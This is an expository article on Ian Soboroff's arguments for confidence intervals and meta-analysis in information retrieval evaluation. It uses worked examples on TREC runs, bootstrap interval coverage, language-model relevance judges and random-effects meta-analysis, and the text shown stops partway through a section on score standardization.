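# Ian Soboroff on confidence intervals and meta-analysis in information retrieval evaluation

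## Why report intervals and effect sizes instead of significance tests?

Information retrieval is the study of how a system should find, in a large body of documents, the ones that answer a person's need. Researchers compare search systems by experiment, and they mostly rely on statistical significance tests to decide whether one system is better than another or scored higher by chance because of the questions used. Ian Soboroff has argued since 2014 that they should instead report how large the difference is and how uncertain it is. Soboroff is a computer scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where he leads the group that organizes the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), according to NIST's staff page *Ian Soboroff* (2019). TREC has built shared data for search experiments every year since 1992. In the 2025 round, 73 groups from 23 countries took part (Soboroff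 and Awad, 2026, *The 34th Text REtrieval Conference*).

### How a retrieval experiment works

The basic tool is the test collection, which consists of a fixed set of documents, a set of topics each describing one search need, and judgments of which documents are relevant to each topic. A research group gives the topics to its system, which returns a ranked list of documents for each one. The complete output is called a run. In the classic TREC task, according to UMBC's lecture slides *Test Collections*, NIST's assessors wrote 50 topics and each participant submitted its top 1,000 documents per topic.

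The early TREC collections held between half a million and a million documents, too many to judge in full for every topic. NIST therefore uses pooling. It takes the highest-ranked documents from many runs (the top 100 per topic in the classic task), removes duplicates, and has human assessors judge the rest. Any document outside the pool counts as not relevant. This assumption isn't strictly true, as Soboroff and Awad acknowledge. Later checks of the early collections found relevant documents that the pools had missed, but the misses were spread evenly across the runs, so comparisons between runs stayed fair. Those comparisons may not be fair when the pools are shallow and the collections are very large.

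Each run then gets a score on each topic, commonly average precision. This is the sum of the precision at the rank of each relevant document the system found, divided by the number of relevant documents that exist for the topic. Precision at a rank is the share of documents down to that rank that are relevant. For example, if a topic has four relevant documents and a system places three of them at ranks 1, 3 and 6 and misses the fourth, the precision values are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/6. They add up to 2.17, and dividing by four gives 0.54. Mistakes near the top lower the score the most. Swapping the first two documents would lower it to 0.42, whereas swapping the documents at ranks 5 and 6 would raise it only to 0.57.

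Mean average precision (MAP) is the mean of these scores over all topics, so it depends on which topics the assessors wrote. Some topics are easy for every system and others are hard for nearly all of them. A different set of fifty topics would therefore have produced a different MAP, and perhaps a different top-ranked system.

### One comparison, three statistics

Smucker, Allan and Carterette (2007), in *A Comparison of Statistical Significance Tests for Information Retrieval Evaluation*, compare two real runs from the third TREC. On 50 topics, system A had a MAP of 0.258 and system B had 0.206. They use a randomization test to check whether the gap of 0.052 is more than luck. The test assumes that A and B are the same system, so it is arbitrary which of the two scores on a topic is labeled A. A computer flips the labels at random, topic by topic, and recalculates the gap. Out of 100,000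 such shuffles, 1,380 gave a gap of at least 0.052 in either direction, for a p-value of 0.0138. The more familiar paired t-test, which uses the score differences on each topic, gave 0.0153.

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis (here, no difference) and every other assumption of the test were true. By convention, researchers call a result significant when p is below 0.05. The p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) explains that it is also not the probability that chance produced the result, because the calculation assumes that chance alone was operating.

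The effect size is the magnitude of the difference, here 0.052 in MAP, or about a quarter of B's score. Some researchers divide it by the standard deviation of the per-topic differences, which gives roughly 0.36 for this pair.

A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method whose ranges contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples. One can compute it for the difference between A and B from the t-test. A p-value of 0.0153 with 50 topics corresponds to a difference of about 2.5 standard errors, so the standard error is about 0.021 and the interval runs from roughly 0.010 to 0.094. The test supports the claim that A is better, and the interval also shows that an advantage of about 0.01 fits the data as well as one nine times that size.

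### The complaint against tests

In *Computing Confidence Intervals for Common IR Measures* (2014), Soboroff mostly measures how reliable confidence intervals are for information retrieval (IR) scores, but he first explains why he wants them. Significance, he writes, does not show that an effect is large or that a user would notice it. The null hypothesis that two systems have the same mean score over all possible topics is a strawman, because this is hardly ever exactly true of systems built differently, so rejecting it is no great achievement. A researcher can also usually get significance by adding topics.

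This last complaint is arithmetic. The t-test computes

t = √n × (mean difference ÷ standard deviation of the differences)

where n is the number of topics, and a larger t means a smaller p. If the per-topic differences scatter as they do for A and B, with a standard deviation of about 0.15, then an observed gain of 0.01 crosses the 0.05 line at around 820 topics. Soboroff goes further and says that common test collections are already large enough to make very small differences significant. As a general claim that looks too strong. With 50 topics and the same scatter, nothing under about 0.042 would pass. It is more plausible for two settings of one system, whose scores rise and fall together from topic to topic, so that the differences scatter much less.

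Tetsuya Sakai of Waseda University made much of the same case six months earlier in *Statistical Reform in Information Retrieval?* (Sakai, 2014). He starts from the formula above: a large t can come from many topics or from a large effect, and one cannot tell which from the p-value alone. His remedy is milder than Soboroff's, since he keeps the p-value and reports the effect size and confidence interval beside it. In his model example, with ten topics, system X beats system Y by 0.16, with p below 0.0029, a standardized effect size of 1.3 and a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.25. Reformers in medicine, psychology and ecology had found over decades that recommendations changed little, and Sakai thinks journal editors and the program chairs of SIGIR, a leading conference in the field, should require effect sizes and intervals. One of his reasons is that later researchers could then combine results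 by meta-analysis, a weighted combination of effect sizes from several experiments, which Soboroff proposed for test collections in 2018.

Neither man's statistics can establish what counts as "visible." Sakai quotes a 1974 rule of thumb from Karen Spärck Jones, a pioneer of the field, that a difference of 5 to 10% is noticeable and anything above 10% is material. By that rule, A's lead over B is material at the point estimate but only just noticeable at the bottom of the interval, where it shrinks to about 5% of B's score. A p-value alone would not show this. But the rule is a convention, and somebody would have to study searchers to find out whether it is sound.

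### How much an interval changes

Replacing a significance test with a confidence interval changes less than one might expect, because both use the same calculation. A t-test at the 0.05 level checks whether the observed difference is more than about two standard errors from zero. The 95% interval extends the same distance to either side of the observed difference, so it excludes zero exactly when the test gives p below 0.05. More generally, the interval contains every value of the difference that the test would not reject.

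A researcher who only checks whether a confidence interval contains zero is running a significance test. Greenland and colleagues, who criticize significance testing, consider using intervals as a cutoff as bad as sorting p-values into two bins. *The reporting of p values, confidence intervals and statistical significance*, a survey of one veterinary journal from 1997 to 2017, found that 61% of the discussion sections that reported intervals interpreted some or all of them as significance tests.

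Confidence intervals show readers the size of an effect and the precision of the estimate, which a significance verdict leaves out. Greenland and colleagues imagine two trials that both observe a difference of 3, one with a standard error of 2 and the other with a standard error of 1. The p-values are 0.13 and 0.003. Readers told only whether each result is significant will think that the trials conflict. The intervals, about −0.9 to 6.9 and 1.0 to 5.0, show that the two estimates agree perfectly and that the second is more precise.

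Intervals also address the objection that the null hypothesis of no difference between systems is a strawman, though that objection is more to the habit of testing only this hypothesis than to testing itself. A researcher could test whether A beats B by at least 0.02, but hardly anyone does. A confidence interval in effect gives the results of all such tests at once.

### In defense of the t-test

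Retrieval researchers kept using significance tests. Urbano, Lima and Hanjalic (2019), in *Statistical Significance Testing in Information Retrieval*, cite a survey of 1,055 papers in which about 75% used some form of test, and they set out to learn which test to trust. Earlier studies could not count a test's mistakes, because with real runs nobody knows whether the two systems truly differ.

Urbano and colleagues used simulation so that they would know whether the null hypothesis was true. They took pairs of runs from eight years of TREC and fitted a model to each pair's per-topic scores. The model has one distribution for each system and a function called a copula that captures how the two systems' scores vary together. They could then draw scores for as many new topics as they liked. When they gave both systems the same distribution, the null hypothesis was true by construction, so every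 significant result was a false alarm, or Type I error. When they shifted one distribution up by a known amount, the null hypothesis was false and they knew the size of the true effect. They did this for five tests, five measures and sets of 25, 50 and 100 topics, and computed over 500 million p-values.

With 50 topics and a threshold of 0.05, the t-test and the randomization test gave false alarms in 5% of cases, as they should. A test based on the bootstrap, which estimates sampling variation by repeatedly drawing from the observed scores with replacement, gave them in 5.9%. The older Wilcoxon and sign tests were unreliable, and became less reliable as the number of topics increased. The recommendation is to use the t-test for differences in mean score.

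This is good evidence that the t-test works on retrieval scores, which are often far from normally distributed. But it doesn't rebut Soboroff, who had already granted that the t-test is robust to that problem. If anything, it supports his case for intervals. A 95% t-based interval contains the differences that a t-test at the 5% level would not reject, so if the test has a 5% false-alarm rate, the interval misses a true difference of zero 5% of the time, as it should.

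When the true difference in average precision was 0.01, with 50 topics, the t-test was significant in only 9.47% of comparisons. So very small differences do not routinely pass at the usual collection size, contrary to what Soboroff suggested. But 7.3% of the significant results favored the worse system. Defenders of testing can fairly reply that these errors made up only 0.69% of all comparisons, and that keeping them rare is useful even if no two systems are ever exactly equal. Still, a reader who sees only the word "significant" can't tell that the comparison was this weak, which a wide confidence interval would have shown.

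### Forty-five comparisons

Soboroff also writes that corrections for multiple comparisons may not be necessary, since comparing intervals is "an analysis method rather than a test." He would compute a separate interval for each system and compare the systems by how their intervals overlap. His argument against corrections is hard to accept as it stands.

Sakai points out that if ten systems were equally good, and the 45 tests comparing each pair were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95⁴⁵, or 0.90. The tests are not independent, because the pairs share systems, but this does not change the expected number of false alarms. The main task of the eighth TREC drew 129 runs, which make 8,256 pairs. If all 129 systems had been equally good, about 413 pairs would still have come out significant. If each test were replaced with the matching interval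 for the difference, about 413 intervals would exclude zero.

Whether the intervals need correcting for multiple comparisons depends on how the researcher uses them. Soboroff has a point if the researcher publishes all 45 as estimates or uses them to pick ideas for a fresh experiment, since they can reasonably be left uncorrected in those cases. But a researcher who reports a difference for every pair whose interval excludes zero is in effect running 45 tests, with the same error rate. For that purpose, Sakai recommends a procedure such as Tukey's HSD test, which limits the chance of any false positive across all the pairs to 5%. Raising the confidence level of each interval from 95% to 99.9% has a similar effect. It keeps the chance that any of the 45 misses its true value at about 5% or below, but makes each interval about two thirds wider.

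### Where the next mean will fall

Soboroff also makes a slip in explaining a 95% interval, which he describes as an estimate of "where the mean would fall in 95% of hypothetically repeated experiments." The 95% is how often the intervals from repeated experiments would contain the true mean. Each experiment produces only an estimate of that mean, with its own error.

A 95% confidence interval will contain the mean from one repeat of the experiment about 83% of the time, if the repeat uses an equal number of fresh topics from the same population. Both observed means vary around the true mean with variance s², where s is the standard error of a mean. Because they are independent, their difference has variance 2s² and standard deviation √2 × s. The original interval extends 1.96 × s to either side of the first mean, so it contains the second mean when the two differ by less than 1.96 ÷ √2 =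 1.39 standard deviations of their difference. A normally distributed difference falls within that limit about 83% of the time.

On average, roughly one repeat experiment in six has a mean outside the original 95% confidence interval. Cumming (2006), in *Understanding Replication*, puts the share that falls inside at 83.4% and reports an internet study suggesting that most researchers in psychology, behavioral neuroscience and medicine believe it is 95%. The share varies from interval to interval, and its distribution is skewed. Half of all intervals would contain about 90% of repeat means or more, while an interval that misses the true mean would contain fewer than half.

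The slip does not affect Soboroff's measurements, because he checks his intervals by counting how often they contain a known mean, which matches the correct definition. It does matter to anyone who uses the interval to predict the next result. A range with a 95% chance of containing that result has to be √2 times as wide as the confidence interval. For systems A and B it runs from about −0.007 to 0.111, so a repeat with 50 new topics could put B slightly ahead, even though the original p-value was 0.015.

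P-values are an even worse guide to what a repeat of the experiment would find. Cumming gives the example of an experiment with 25 observations and a one-tailed p-value of 0.067 (a one-tailed p-value counts only differences in one direction). Even if the true effect is exactly the size observed, 95% of identical repeats would give a p-value anywhere between 0 and 0.56.

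## How is an interval for a retrieval score computed, and how reliable is it?

In his 2014 paper, Soboroff compares four ways to compute a 95% confidence interval for a system's mean score. His example is weaver1, a run from the main task of the eighth TREC. Its 50 average precision scores have a mean (MAP) of 0.2175 and a standard deviation of about 0.24. Since the standard deviation is larger than the mean and no score can fall below zero, the distribution must be lopsided, with many low scores and a few high ones.

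### Four methods

The standard interval is based on the t distribution. Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of the number of topics, 50, gives a standard error of 0.0343. The t multiplier for 50 topics is about 2.01, so the interval extends 0.069 on either side of the mean, from about 0.149 to 0.286. The method assumes that the means of repeated samples would be roughly normally distributed, which is safer to assume when there are more topics and when the scores are more symmetric.

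The other three methods use the bootstrap. In the percentile method, a computer draws 50 scores at random from weaver1's 50, with replacement, so that some topics come up twice or more and others not at all. It takes the mean of the draw, repeats this 5,000 times and sorts the means. The interval is the middle 95% of them, from the 125th value to the 4,875th. Soboroff's illustration of this step mistakenly gives the endpoints as the 250th and "5,750th" of the 5,000 means. He presumably meant the 4,750th, but the 250th and 4,750th values bound a 90% interval.

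The bootstrap-t method also computes the standard error of each draw. It subtracts the original mean from the draw's mean and divides by that standard error. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of these ratios replace the values from the t table. When the scores are skewed, the two percentiles differ in size, so the interval extends further on one side. Soboroff writes that one can "compute or look up" the critical values from the t distribution, but looking them up would just give the standard interval, making the resampling pointless. His bootstrap-t results differ from his standard ones, so his program evidently did something else, though his description doesn't make clear what.

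BCa, short for bias-corrected and accelerated, keeps the sorted means of the percentile method but changes where to cut them. The cut points are

Φ( z₀ + (z₀ + z) ÷ (1 − a(z₀ + z)) )

where z is −1.96 for the lower end and 1.96 for the upper, and Φ converts a normal score into a percentile. The bias correction z₀ is zero if exactly half of the bootstrap means fall below the original mean. The acceleration a measures skewness. To compute it, according to optimagic's *Bootstrap Confidence Intervals*, the documentation of a Python library, one leaves out each observation in turn and recalculates the statistic. For a mean, a works out as the skewness of the scores divided by 6√n. Suppose 50 scores have a skewness of 1.5. Then a is about 0.035, z₀ will be about the same, and the cuts move from the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles to roughly the 3.9th and 98.5th. This shifts the whole interval upward,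 toward the long tail.

On weaver1 the four intervals have nearly the same width.

### Soboroff's coverage test

To measure how often such intervals contain the true mean, Soboroff treats weaver1's 50 scores as the population, so the true mean is known to be 0.2175. He draws 1,000 samples of 50 from these scores with replacement, computes an interval from each, and counts how many contain 0.2175. The share was 0.919 for the standard interval, 0.940 for the percentile method, 0.909 for bootstrap-t and 0.939 for BCa. With 1,000 samples, each figure is uncertain by about 0.015 either way. The standard interval therefore falls short of 0.95 for this run, but its gap from the percentile method could be due to chance.

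He then did the same for 691 runs from eight test collections, six from TREC and two from NTCIR, a similar evaluation series based in Japan. Each collection had between 50 and 150 topics. He scored the TREC runs with MAP, precision at ranks 10, 30 and 1,000, and two other common measures, and the NTCIR runs with several measures that use graded relevance. Coverage averaged 0.94 to 0.95 for three of the methods and about 0.90 for bootstrap-t.

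Coverage was much worse for some runs that scored zero on most topics. If a run scores above zero on only two of 50 topics, a sample of 50 has a 13% chance (0.96⁵⁰) of missing both. Every score in such a sample is zero, so all four methods give an interval from zero to zero, which excludes the true mean. Coverage for that run therefore can't exceed 87%, or 64% if only one topic has a nonzero score.

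Soboroff recommends the standard interval for anyone with statistical software and the percentile method for anyone without it, because the percentile method takes only a few lines of code in any language. He sees no benefit in the extra work of BCa and advises against bootstrap-t. For a new measure or collection, he suggests computing several kinds of interval and checking their coverage in the same way.

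This check is probably too generous, because it treats the 50 topics as the whole population, and a real population includes topics unlike any of them. If one topic in a hundred gave a near-perfect score, about 60% of 50-topic collections would contain no such topic, and resampling those collections could never produce one.

An earlier study used a less circular check. Cormack and Lynam (2006), in *Statistical precision of information retrieval evaluation*, introduced bootstrap intervals for average precision and MAP eight years before Soboroff's paper. They treated a test collection as one of many similar collections whose documents come from an infinite pool. They split the documents of the sixth TREC at random into halves, and their model accurately predicted how far the systems' results on the two halves would agree. They also meant their framework to supply inputs for meta-analysis.

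### Coverage with a known true mean

Ian Arawjo of the Université de Montréal tested the same four methods on simulated scores in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026). He wanted to choose defaults for evalstats, a Python package for analyzing small evaluations of AI systems, in which test items correspond to topics. He specified the score distributions himself, so he knew each true mean. For graded scores between 0 and 1, he used 14 shapes, including flat, strongly skewed and two-humped ones and one in which 70% of the scores are zero. For binary scores, he used 12 pass rates from 2% to 98%. He drew 2,000 samples for each combination of shape and sample size.

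Coverage of 95% intervals with 50 topics or items:

| Method | weaver1, resampled | Simulated graded scores | Simulated binary scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard t | 0.919 | 0.927 | 0.878 |
| Bootstrap percentile | 0.940 | 0.923 | 0.878 |
| Bootstrap-t | 0.909 | 0.922 | 0.772 |
| BCa | 0.939 | 0.934 | 0.879 |
| Logit-t | – | 0.951 | – |
| Wilson | – | – | 0.952 |

Average precision is a graded score, so the third column applies to MAP. The binary column would apply to a measure such as whether the top document is relevant. For such measures, Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions.

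The graded figures are averages over shapes that Arawjo chose partly to be difficult, so they don't predict the coverage for a typical run. He also drew small samples from large real benchmarks and treated the full benchmark's mean as the truth. With 50 graded scores, the percentile interval contained that mean 94.5% of the time and the standard interval 94.8%. With 50 topics, a nominal 95% interval for MAP probably has a true coverage between 92% and 95%. That is slightly worse than Soboroff reported, but good enough for most purposes.

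In the worst combination of distribution shape and sample size, however, the standard interval contained the true mean only 38% of the time, and the three bootstrap methods did no better.

Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items. For the mean of graded scores, the standard interval that Soboroff prefers has nearly the same coverage, so the warning applies about equally to it. Arawjo chooses the logit-t interval, which is based on the transformation log(x ÷ (1 − x)). This maps the range from 0 to 1 onto the whole number line. A t interval is computed on that scale and its endpoints are converted back, so they can't fall outside 0 and 1. From weaver1's mean and standard error, this gives about 0.156 to 0.294, a little higher than the standard interval. For a sample with no variation, evalstats switches to an exact interval for proportions, which for 50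 zeros runs from 0 to about 0.07 instead of having zero width. The worst-case coverage of logit-t was 90%, and its intervals were only about 4% wider on average than the standard ones.

There is some evidence that this carries over to retrieval. *Bootstrap confidence intervals for mean average precision* examines a bootstrap that uses the same transformation and finds it very accurate at every confidence level tried.

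Arawjo's results also cast doubt on Soboroff's advice against bootstrap-t. On graded scores, bootstrap-t did about as well as the percentile method at 50 items and slightly better at 100. It may have performed poorly in 2014 because of how Soboroff programmed it.

### When the scores themselves are wrong

All of these methods assume each topic's score is exact and estimate only how much the mean would vary with other topics. If the relevance judgments are consistently biased in one direction, adding topics narrows the interval around the wrong value.

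This matters more now that researchers use language models to judge relevance. In *Reliable Confidence Intervals for Information Retrieval Evaluation Using Generative A.I.*, Oosterhuis, Jagerman and colleagues (2024) had the open-source model Flan-UL2 judge documents that human assessors had already judged. They scored rankings by discounted cumulative gain, which adds up the relevance grades of the top ten documents, giving less weight to lower ranks. On the TREC Deep Learning track's collections, the keyword-ranking formula BM25 scored 8.25 with human judgments and 12.93 with the model's.

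The errors also changed which ranking scored higher. With the human judgments, a ranking in perfect order by those judgments scored 19.00, and a ranking by the language model scored 12.81. With the model's own judgments, its ranking scored 23.73, and the ranking based on human judgments scored 17.44.

The remedy is to have people judge a small share of the queries and to use them to measure the model's errors. In the simpler of the two methods that Oosterhuis and colleagues propose, prediction-powered inference, the estimate is

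mean model-based score over all N queries + mean of (human-based score − model-based score) over the n queries with human judgments

The estimate's standard error is √(σ²ₑ ÷ n + σ²ₚ ÷ N), where σₑ is the standard deviation of the errors and σₚ that of the model-based scores. The second term is small when there are many queries. The first is small only if the model's errors are consistent, since a constant bias cancels out and does not add to σₑ. If the model's judgments are erratic, the interval can be wider than one computed from the human judgments alone.

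The second method, conformal risk control, starts with the probabilities the model assigns to each relevance grade. It shifts them up and down until the resulting range contains the score based on human judgments often enough on the judged queries. It can also give an interval for a single query.

For BM25 on the Deep Learning data, an ordinary bootstrap of the human judgments needed at least 40 queries to reach 95% coverage. Prediction-powered inference needed fewer than 20 and conformal risk control fewer than 30. On Robust04, an older TREC collection, the bootstrap had not quite reached 95% at 100 queries, while the new methods needed fewer than 40 and fewer than 50, respectively. Prediction-powered inference gave wider intervals than the bootstrap on the Deep Learning data. Conformal risk control gave the narrowest intervals on both collections.

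Flan-UL2 was not among the strongest models even then, and better judgments would narrow these intervals. But the correction is still needed when a model agrees closely with people. In Arawjo's simulations of five-point ratings, significance tests on uncorrected model scores gave the most false positives when common agreement statistics were between 0.80 and 0.90, a range researchers usually call "almost perfect." Both studies also treat the human judgments as correct, so their intervals don't account for assessors' errors.

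### Splitting the documents

Soboroff returned to the width of the interval three years later with two co-authors. Voorhees, Samarov and Soboroff (2017), in *Using Replicates in Information Retrieval Evaluation*, start from a common model of retrieval scores:

score = overall mean + topic effect + system effect + error

The model doesn't account for some systems doing unusually well or badly on particular topics. Earlier work had found this interaction between topic and system to be large, but with only one score for each system on each topic, one can't separate the interaction from the error.

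They solve this by producing several scores, or replicates, from one run. They randomly split the documents into two or more parts, cut the run's ranking and the relevance judgments down to the documents in each part, and score each part separately. With two scores per system and topic, they can add an interaction term to the model. To get intervals, they randomly reassign the residuals (the differences between the actual scores and the model's predictions) across systems and topics and refit the model, repeating this 10,000 times. The interval for a system effect is the middle 95% of its estimates. Every part must contain at least one relevant document for each topic.

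In slides also titled *Using Replicates in Information Retrieval Evaluation*, Voorhees reports that adding the interaction term reduced the mean length of the intervals for MAP from 0.088 to 0.039 on TREC-8, with the documents split into two parts. At the 0.05 level, the method found significant differences in 91.0% of the 8,256 pairs of runs, compared with 76.6% for a randomization test and 50.4% for a t-test, even though she corrected only the new method for multiple comparisons.

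The t-test may have been a weak baseline. A paired t-test and a randomization test usually agree closely, as they did for systems A and B. The gap of 26 percentage points therefore suggests that this t-test did not pair scores by topic.

More importantly, the shorter interval is best read as a statement about how systems compare on these 50 topics, given other documents of the same kind. When the score difference between two systems varies from topic to topic, a paired t-test counts that variation as uncertainty about new topics. The replicates model assigns it to the interaction between systems and topics and removes it from the error, which leaves mostly variation between parts of the document set on the same topics. Splitting the documents adds no information about other topics, so the interval can't show how the systems would compare on 50 new ones.

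Voorhees also tested whether the results depend on the random split by comparing the decisions from 11 splits into two parts. On the eighth TREC with MAP, the decision differed in at least one split for 7.8% of pairs, and for 86 pairs the splits divided six to five. With precision at rank 10, the decision differed for 13.4% of pairs. She notes that these are probably the pairs researchers care about, and concludes that relying on a single split is unwise. When she counted a pair as different only if it was found different in all 11 splits, the method still separated 86.6% of pairs. This is reassuring about the choice of split, but all 11 splits used the same topics and judgments.

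In *System Effect Estimation by Sharding* (2021), Faggioli and Ferro tried to reproduce the method from its published description, since no code was public. On the third TREC, with two parts and average precision, they found 749 significantly different pairs, compared with 743 in the original. Their intervals were about half as long, averaging 0.016 instead of 0.029. They came close to the original lengths by trimming far fewer bootstrap estimates than the description called for, but could not establish that this explained the difference.

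Faggioli and Ferro also examined where the extra significant pairs come from. Voorhees and her co-authors had used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results to 5%. Tukey's HSD, which Sakai recommends, is stricter. On the eighth TREC collection, split into five parts, Faggioli and Ferro found about 5,100 significant pairs with conventional analysis of variance and Tukey's HSD. Switching to Benjamini-Hochberg added about 1,760, and switching to the bootstrap added another 375. The extra pairs were less stable. When one random split found no difference between two systems, another agreed about 96% of the time under the strictest method and 87% under the bootstrap.

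A count of significant pairs can't show which method makes better decisions, since a rule that called every pair different would score 100%. Even if all the p-values are right, about 375 of the 7,510 pairs that the two-part method called different on the eighth TREC could be false positives under the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. Counting the mistakes would require simulated scores like those of Urbano and colleagues.

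## How does Soboroff combine results from several test collections?

Even a well-computed confidence interval from one test collection describes only one set of documents. A technique that helps on news articles may do nothing for web pages, so researchers are usually advised to test on several collections, but they have no agreed way to draw a conclusion from the combined results. In *Meta-Analysis for Retrieval Experiments Involving Multiple Test Collections* (2018), Soboroff proposes using meta-analysis, the method medical researchers use to combine clinical trials.

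### Why not average the scores?

The main obstacle is incomplete relevance judgments. Average precision divides by the number of known relevant documents, which depends on how many documents the assessors judged. The system in the earlier example places relevant documents at ranks 1, 3 and 6 and scores 0.54 when four are known. If the assessors judged more documents and found four more relevant ones, none of which the system had retrieved, its score would drop to 0.27 with no change in the ranking. Topics also differ in difficulty. A MAP of 0.25 on one collection may therefore reflect better searching than 0.30 on another, and the average of the two means little.

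Comparing two systems within a collection is safer because both are scored on the same topics and judgments, so Soboroff combines effects rather than scores. Incomplete judgments can still change the size of an effect. Suppose a second system places the same three documents at ranks 2, 3 and 6. It trails the first by 0.125 with four known relevant documents and by half as much with eight, but the ratio of the two scores is 1.3 in both cases. This is a good reason to look at ratios as well as differences, and Soboroff calculates both.

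### The calculation

The researcher first chooses a baseline and a treatment, which is usually the baseline with one change, and runs both on every collection. The effect y in each collection is the treatment's mean score minus the baseline's, or the logarithm of the ratio of the two means. On the logarithmic scale, doubling a score and halving it are equally far from zero. A researcher who uses the logarithm converts the final result back into a ratio.

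Each effect y has a variance v, the square of its standard error, and gets the weight w = 1/v, so more precise results count for more. The simplest summary is the weighted average Σwy ÷ Σw, where Σ means a sum over the collections. Its standard error is 1 ÷ √Σw.

This is the fixed-effect model. Its confidence interval rests on the assumption that the true effect is the same in every collection, so that the results differ only by sampling error. That is hard to believe of a search technique tried on both newspapers and web pages. Soboroff uses a random-effects model, in which the true effects vary around an average and the analysis estimates that average. The model needs an estimate of how much they vary, which he gets from a standard method named after Rebecca DerSimonian and Nan Laird. For k collections:

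Q = Σwy² − (Σwy)² ÷ Σw

C = Σw − Σw² ÷ Σw

T² = (Q − (k − 1)) ÷ C, or zero if this is negative

Q measures how far the effects scatter around their weighted average, compared with their standard errors. According to *Power analysis for random‐effects meta‐analysis*, its expected value is (k − 1) + Cτ², where τ² is the true variance between studies. Setting the observed Q equal to this and solving for τ² gives the formula for T². The formula gives a negative value when the effects vary less across collections than sampling error alone would predict. A variance can't be negative, so the method sets T² to zero in that case.

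The last step adds T² to the variance of every effect and repeats the weighted average:

w* = 1 ÷ (v + T²)

summary effect = Σw*y ÷ Σw*, with standard error 1 ÷ √Σw*

The 95% interval conventionally extends 1.96 standard errors to each side.

Here is an invented example with three collections, one of which has four times as many topics as the others.

| Collection | Topics | Difference | Standard error | Fixed-effect weight | Random-effects weight |
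|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 17% | 28% |
| B | 50 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 17% | 28% |
| C | 200 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 67% | 44% |

The weights 1/v are 2,500, 2,500 and 10,000. The fixed-effect summary is 0.020, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.036. Q is 11 − 6 = 5 and C is 7,500, so T² is (5 − 2) ÷ 7,500 = 0.0004. The true effects appear to vary between collections with a standard deviation of about 0.02. Adding 0.0004 to each variance makes the weights more equal, which is appropriate because collection C is precise but still only one collection. The summary rises to 0.027 and the interval widens to −0.003 to 0.056. The treatment clearly helps under the fixed-effect model but may not help on average under the random-effects model.

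*Ranger* (2023), by Sertkan, Althammer and Hofstätter, presents a Python toolkit built on Soboroff's proposal and uses the same formulas. However, its formula for Q has a misprint, with y squared inside the second sum as well as the first. Code that follows the printed formula would give a Q of about 11 in the example above and make T² three times too large.

### Too few collections

Medical statisticians have become more cautious about this method. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter of Cochrane's handbook for reviewers of medical evidence, report that other estimators of the between-study variance perform better than DerSimonian and Laird's. They add that the choice of estimator seldom changes the summary effect much.

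The interval is a bigger worry because the usual formula treats T² as known exactly, when an estimate from a handful of studies is very rough. The interval therefore tends to be too narrow. One remedy, the Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman adjustment, rescales the standard error and replaces 1.96 with a multiplier from the t distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. For three studies the multiplier is 4.30. In the example, the adjusted interval runs from −0.037 to 0.091, which is too wide to be much use. Deeks and colleagues consider neither interval fully satisfactory when there are only two or three studies, and advise calculating both.

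### Reading a forest plot

Meta-analysts usually show their results in a forest plot, which has one row for each study. A block marks the study's estimated effect, and a horizontal line through it shows the confidence interval. The block's area is proportional to the study's weight. A diamond at the bottom shows the summary effect. A vertical line marks no effect, which is 0 for a difference or 1 for a ratio.

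In a forest plot of the example, the line for collection A would run from 0.021 to 0.099, to the right of zero. B's would run from −0.019 to 0.059 and C's from −0.010 to 0.030. C would have the shortest line and the largest block. Someone counting significant results would see one success and two failures. The plot also shows that all three estimates are positive and that A's is much larger than the other two, which might lead a researcher to ask how A's documents differ.

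### Does stemming help?

Soboroff tries the method on two old techniques. One is stemming, which reduces words to a common form so that a search for "connected" also finds "connecting." His baseline is the ATIRE search engine with the BM25 ranking formula, and the treatment adds the Krovetz stemmer, which checks shortened words against a dictionary. He runs both on ten test collections.

Some of these collections share documents. This is common at TREC, where a track may use the same documents for several years with new topics each year. The results from such collections aren't independent. If stemming happens to suit one set of documents, it will look good in every collection built on them, and counting each collection separately would overstate the evidence for stemming. Soboroff therefore groups the collections, which leaves four effects to combine.

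The summary difference is 0.01, with a 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.04. As a ratio, it is 1.05, with an interval from 0.96 to 1.14, so stemming's average effect could be anything from a 4% loss to a 14% gain. By Spärck Jones's rule of thumb, that loss would be too small to notice, but the gain would be material. Reporting the result only as "not significant" would hide this range of possible effects.

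Grouping is the right choice, but it leaves only four effects for estimating the variation between document sets. With the same standard error and the t multiplier for four studies (3.18), the interval for the difference would run from about −0.03 to 0.05. The width also depends on how the variance formula treats the topics that both runs share.

The second technique is pseudo-relevance feedback, in which the system runs a query, treats the top results as relevant, adds some of their terms to the query and searches again. This supplies useful words the searcher didn't think of when the top results are good, but makes the search worse when they are bad. The summary difference is again 0.01, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.04.

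An average close to zero could combine large gains in some collections with losses in others. Deeks and colleagues warn that readers often misunderstand the interval around a random-effects summary. It shows the uncertainty about the average effect, so with enough studies it can be very narrow even if the effects vary widely. The rows of the forest plot and the value of T² are therefore as important as the diamond.

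### The rival method: score standardization

Retrieval researchers already had a way to compare results across collections. In *Score Standardization for Robust Comparison of Retrieval Systems* (2007), Webber, Moffat and Zobel proposed adjusting each topic's scores for the topic's difficulty, using the runs that research groups had submitted when the collection was built. They developed the idea in *Score standardization for inter-collection comparison of retrieval systems* (2008), arguing that standardized scores depend so little on the collection that researchers can compare systems tested on different collections.

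The calculation has two steps. If x is a system's score on a topic, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the reference runs' scores on it, then

z = (x − μ) ÷ σ

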